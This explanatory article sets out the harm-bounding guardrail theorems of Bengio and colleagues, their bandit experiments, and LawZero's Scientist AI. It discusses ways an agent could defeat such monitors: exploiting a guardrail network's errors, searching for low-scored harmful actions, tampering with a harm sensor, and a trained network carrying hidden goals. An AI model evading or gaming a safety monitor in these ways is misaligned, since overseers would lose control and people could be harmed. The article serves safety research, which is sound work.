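The first theorem assumes that observations are drawn independently from the same distribution. The hypotheses must form a countable list, no two of them may predict exactly the same observations, and the true one must be on the list with a prior above zero. The gate picks the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted danger, and uses that predicted danger as the score. After some finite number of observations, this score is never below the true danger.

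The proof starts from a 1949 theorem by Doob, which implies that the posterior weight of the truth converges to 1. From some point on, the truth therefore outweighs every other hypothesis. The hypothesis that the gate picks then has no more weight than the truth, but its product of weight and predicted danger is at least as high, so its predicted danger must be at least as high too.

This argument depends on convergence and does not give a value for N. Suppose the floor is slippery but that hypothesis has a prior of only 1%. Before any brake test, the products of prior and risk are 0.99 · 1% = 0.99% for dry and 0.01 · 30% = 0.3% for slippery. The gate picks the dry hypothesis, scores the drive at 1% and allows it. A single failed brake test would raise the score to 30%, but the robot may already have fallen by then.

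Convergence takes longer when the hypotheses make more similar predictions about the data. With these success rates, about five tests on a slippery floor are typically enough to offset a prior of 99 to 1 in favour of a dry floor. If the rates were 89% and 90%, it would take about 8,500 tests. The assumption about the data also fails for a learning agent, because its observations depend on a policy that keeps changing.

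### Data without that property

The second theorem allows observations to depend on earlier ones and on the agent's actions, and it allows several hypotheses to predict the same observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior weight. For a prior of 50% and a δ of 5%, that bound is 2.5%.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight. Suppose the floor is slippery and both hypotheses have a weight of 50%, so the inverse is 2. The next brake test has a 30% chance of succeeding, which would lower the true hypothesis's weight to 25% and raise the inverse to 4. It has a 70% chance of failing, which would raise the weight to 87.5% and lower the inverse to 1.14. The expected inverse is 0.3 · 4 + 0.7 · 1.14 = 2, the same as before. Evidence can mislead the robot, but it never raises the inverse on average.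 By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

The gate sorts the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier hypotheses. It scores an action by the highest danger that any hypothesis in this plausible set predicts. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis always stays in the set, so the score never falls below the true danger of any action. Because this bound holds for all actions at once, it also prevents the winner's curse, as SafeOpt's intervals do.

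This theorem does not need the posterior to converge. When data are scarce, the plausible set is large and the gate rejects more actions, much as a robust shield does. With α at 2.4%, the robot may drive past the stairs only after four successful brake tests in a row, which lower the weight of the slippery-floor hypothesis to 1.2%. If the floor is slippery, the chance of four straight successes is 0.8%.

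Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that needs no plausible set. It takes the highest product of weight and danger among the hypotheses and divides it by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. After two successful tests, the bound is 3%/2.5%, or 120%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. They recommend the plausible set for this reason, although it is harder to compute.

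### How much prior weight the truth needs

Nobody knows in advance which hypothesis is true, so designers have to choose α for the least likely hypothesis they want to protect. With a δ of 5%, α must be below 2.5% for a hypothesis with a prior of 50%, below 0.05% for a prior of 1%, and below 0.005% for one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. A lower α keeps unlikely hypotheses in the set for longer. In the robot example, lowering α from 2.4% to just under 0.05% raises the required number of successful tests from four to seven. Three extra tests are a modest burden with two hypotheses, but a long list may nearly always contain one that predicts a disaster.

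If the truth has a prior of zero, no data can raise its weight, and both theorems fail. The paper gives an example in which the posterior never settles. Suppose two hypotheses put the success rate of a brake test at 80% and 20%, but the true rate is 50%. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% hypothesis by four, and each failure divides them by four, so the robot becomes almost certain of each hypothesis at different times. The effect on safety can be worse. If no hypothesis includes the loose carpet at the top of the stairs, every hypothesis may put the danger at 1%, so even the most cautious one does not help.

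With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions come closest to the truth. But closeness is measured on the observations, so a hypothesis that predicts brake tests well may still underestimate the danger of the carpet. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on a forum, argues that checking whether the truth is on the list amounts to checking whether the system's model of the world is adequate, which was the original safety problem. SafeOpt has a similar difficulty with its limit on the norm.

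The critique's further claim that the guarantee has no approximate version goes slightly too far, because the same proof works for any hypothesis that predicts at least as much danger as the truth and gives the data nearly as much probability. However, small differences in probability multiply across observations. If a hypothesis gives each observation 1% less probability than the truth does, then after 1,000 observations the probability it gives the data is lower by a factor of 23,000.

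### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the gates on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown rewards. Each of 10 arms has 10 yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden vector determines which features are rewarded, and an arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has. Each reward also includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible hidden vectors, all equally likely at the start, so the program can compute the posterior exactly.

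The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds the expected average reward of the best arm, which is about 4.1. An arm with an average reward of 4 explodes on about 45% of pulls, and one with an average of 3 on about 13%, so profit and safety conflict by design. Otherwise, an episode ends after 25 pulls or when the gate refuses every arm.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared the two cautious gates with one that used the averaged danger and one that used the true danger, which the other gates had no access to.

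- The cheating gate had almost no explosions at low thresholds but many at a threshold of 10%. If every pull had a danger of 10%, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 93%.
- The averaged gate had no explosions at low thresholds. At higher ones it had many, and it generally earned less than the cheating gate.
- The gate from the second theorem refused almost everything when α was close to 0, even at high thresholds. When α was close to 1 it rarely refused anything, and explosions were frequent.
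- The gate from the first theorem was about as restrictive as the second with a low α, although its assumptions did not hold here.

For intermediate values of α, the second cautious gate performed much like the averaged one, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment shows no clear advantage for caution. That may be because the program drew each hidden vector from the same prior that the gates used, which makes the averaged danger correct on average over many episodes. A test with a wrong prior would give better evidence about whether the benefits of caution outweigh its drawbacks.

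In another test, the agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no gate and no explosions. The theorem guarantees that the cautious score is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is informative only if α is below about 0.1%. For larger values of α, the score was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true danger of 50%, a large α usually made the score too low, and the good overall rate came from less dangerous arms.

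### A posterior that is still training

A program can calculate the weight of every hypothesis when there are only 1,024, but a realistic list is far too long for that, so a neural network has to estimate the posterior. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors agrees that obtaining the posterior is probably the hard part. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

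Bengio replies in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such a network can approach the exact posterior with enough computation and does not need unlimited data. This helps because engineers can add computation without letting the agent have more accidents. But the second theorem only removes the need to wait for observations. The network's training still has to converge, and neither theorem covers a gate used before then.

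The cautious gate is especially sensitive to errors in small weights. Suppose that after the two successful brake tests, the network gives the slippery floor a weight of 1% instead of the correct 10%. The averaged danger falls from 3.9% to 1.3%. With α at 2.4%, the cautious danger falls from 30% to 1%, because the slippery floor drops out of the plausible set. A program that samples hypotheses from the posterior can also miss an unlikely one. For example, 1,000 samples have a 61% chance of missing a hypothesis with a weight of 0.05%. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to search for cautious hypotheses, but they leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

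Too much caution is another open problem. A simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still predict that some harmless, untried action is disastrous. The gate then rejects the action, which prevents the agent from collecting the evidence that would refute the hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could supply this evidence by demonstrating safe behaviour, so the agent would not have to experiment. They do not yet have a bound on how much the gate would restrict the agent.

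The gate also needs to learn what counts as harm. The designers don't have to write a rule for this, but they need a source of data about harm, and the paper leaves building one to future work. Suppose a sensor at the foot of the stairs reports falls. The hypotheses "harm means that the robot fell" and "harm means that the sensor reported a fall" predict the same data as long as the sensor works, so their relative weights do not change. With a low enough α, both stay in the plausible set. The gate can then refuse a move that would disable the sensor, provided tampering counts as harm under the first hypothesis. Once the sensor has failed, its records increase the weight of the second hypothesis relative to the first, so this protection works best against the first instance of tampering.

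### LawZero's guardrail

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero planned a system, Scientist AI, to estimate the chance that an agent's action would cause harm and block actions that were too risky. The organisation set out its safety argument in July 2026.

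*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to approximate the posterior over statements about the world. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set limit. With a limit of 1, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 3.9%, because the log-odds rise by 3.7. It releases an answer that raises the probability from 10% to 20%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.8, even though the probability itself rises by more than in the first case.

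This guardrail uses the averaged danger, so the guarantee for the most cautious hypothesis does not apply to it. Bengio and colleagues propose lowering the threshold by a margin to allow for errors in the network. If the estimate is off by at most two percentage points, for example, a 5% threshold becomes 3%. But designers have to know the size of the error to set the margin, and they leave measuring it to future work. Bengio and colleagues also assume only that large errors become rare among the questions the system receives. An agent that searches for harmful actions with low scores would make large errors more common.

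The first of the paper's two safety results is that the guardrail becomes safe as the network approaches the exact posterior, provided that a guardrail with the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment. That condition may not hold, because small increases in danger add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.5 could together raise a danger from 0.1% to about 13%.

The second result applies at every step of training and limits the probability that training has produced a dangerous network to C · R. R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised networks at any one level of training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof is a weighted average over the loss levels, so the hard part is showing that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated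 errors. In their example, a chatbot's guardrail has to misjudge 100 turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A guardrail that misjudges a manipulative phrase once will probably misjudge it for many users. The paper acknowledges that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and that tests could refute a claim that R is small but not prove it.

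More importantly, the second result is about hidden goals in the network. The paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which are typical of a score that has not converged. It also measures danger by the exact posterior instead of by what happens, so the guarantee does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal.

The true hypothesis still has to be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues reply that their hypotheses can be computer programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. But including more hypotheses leaves less prior weight for the true one, even as it becomes more likely to be included, and their prior falls exponentially with program length. If each extra bit halves the prior, a true hypothesis that is 100 bits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. For the cautious gate to protect it with a δ of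 5%, α would have to be below 4 · 10⁻³².

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a different objection: if the guardrail has to be as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. The paper proves that a filter weaker than the model it protects cannot reliably block all harmful prompts. One possible answer is that predicting harm and carrying out a task are different skills, but the guardrail would still have to understand everything the agent proposes.

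LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. In November 2026, Be Giant reported that researchers in Montreal were still building Scientist AI.
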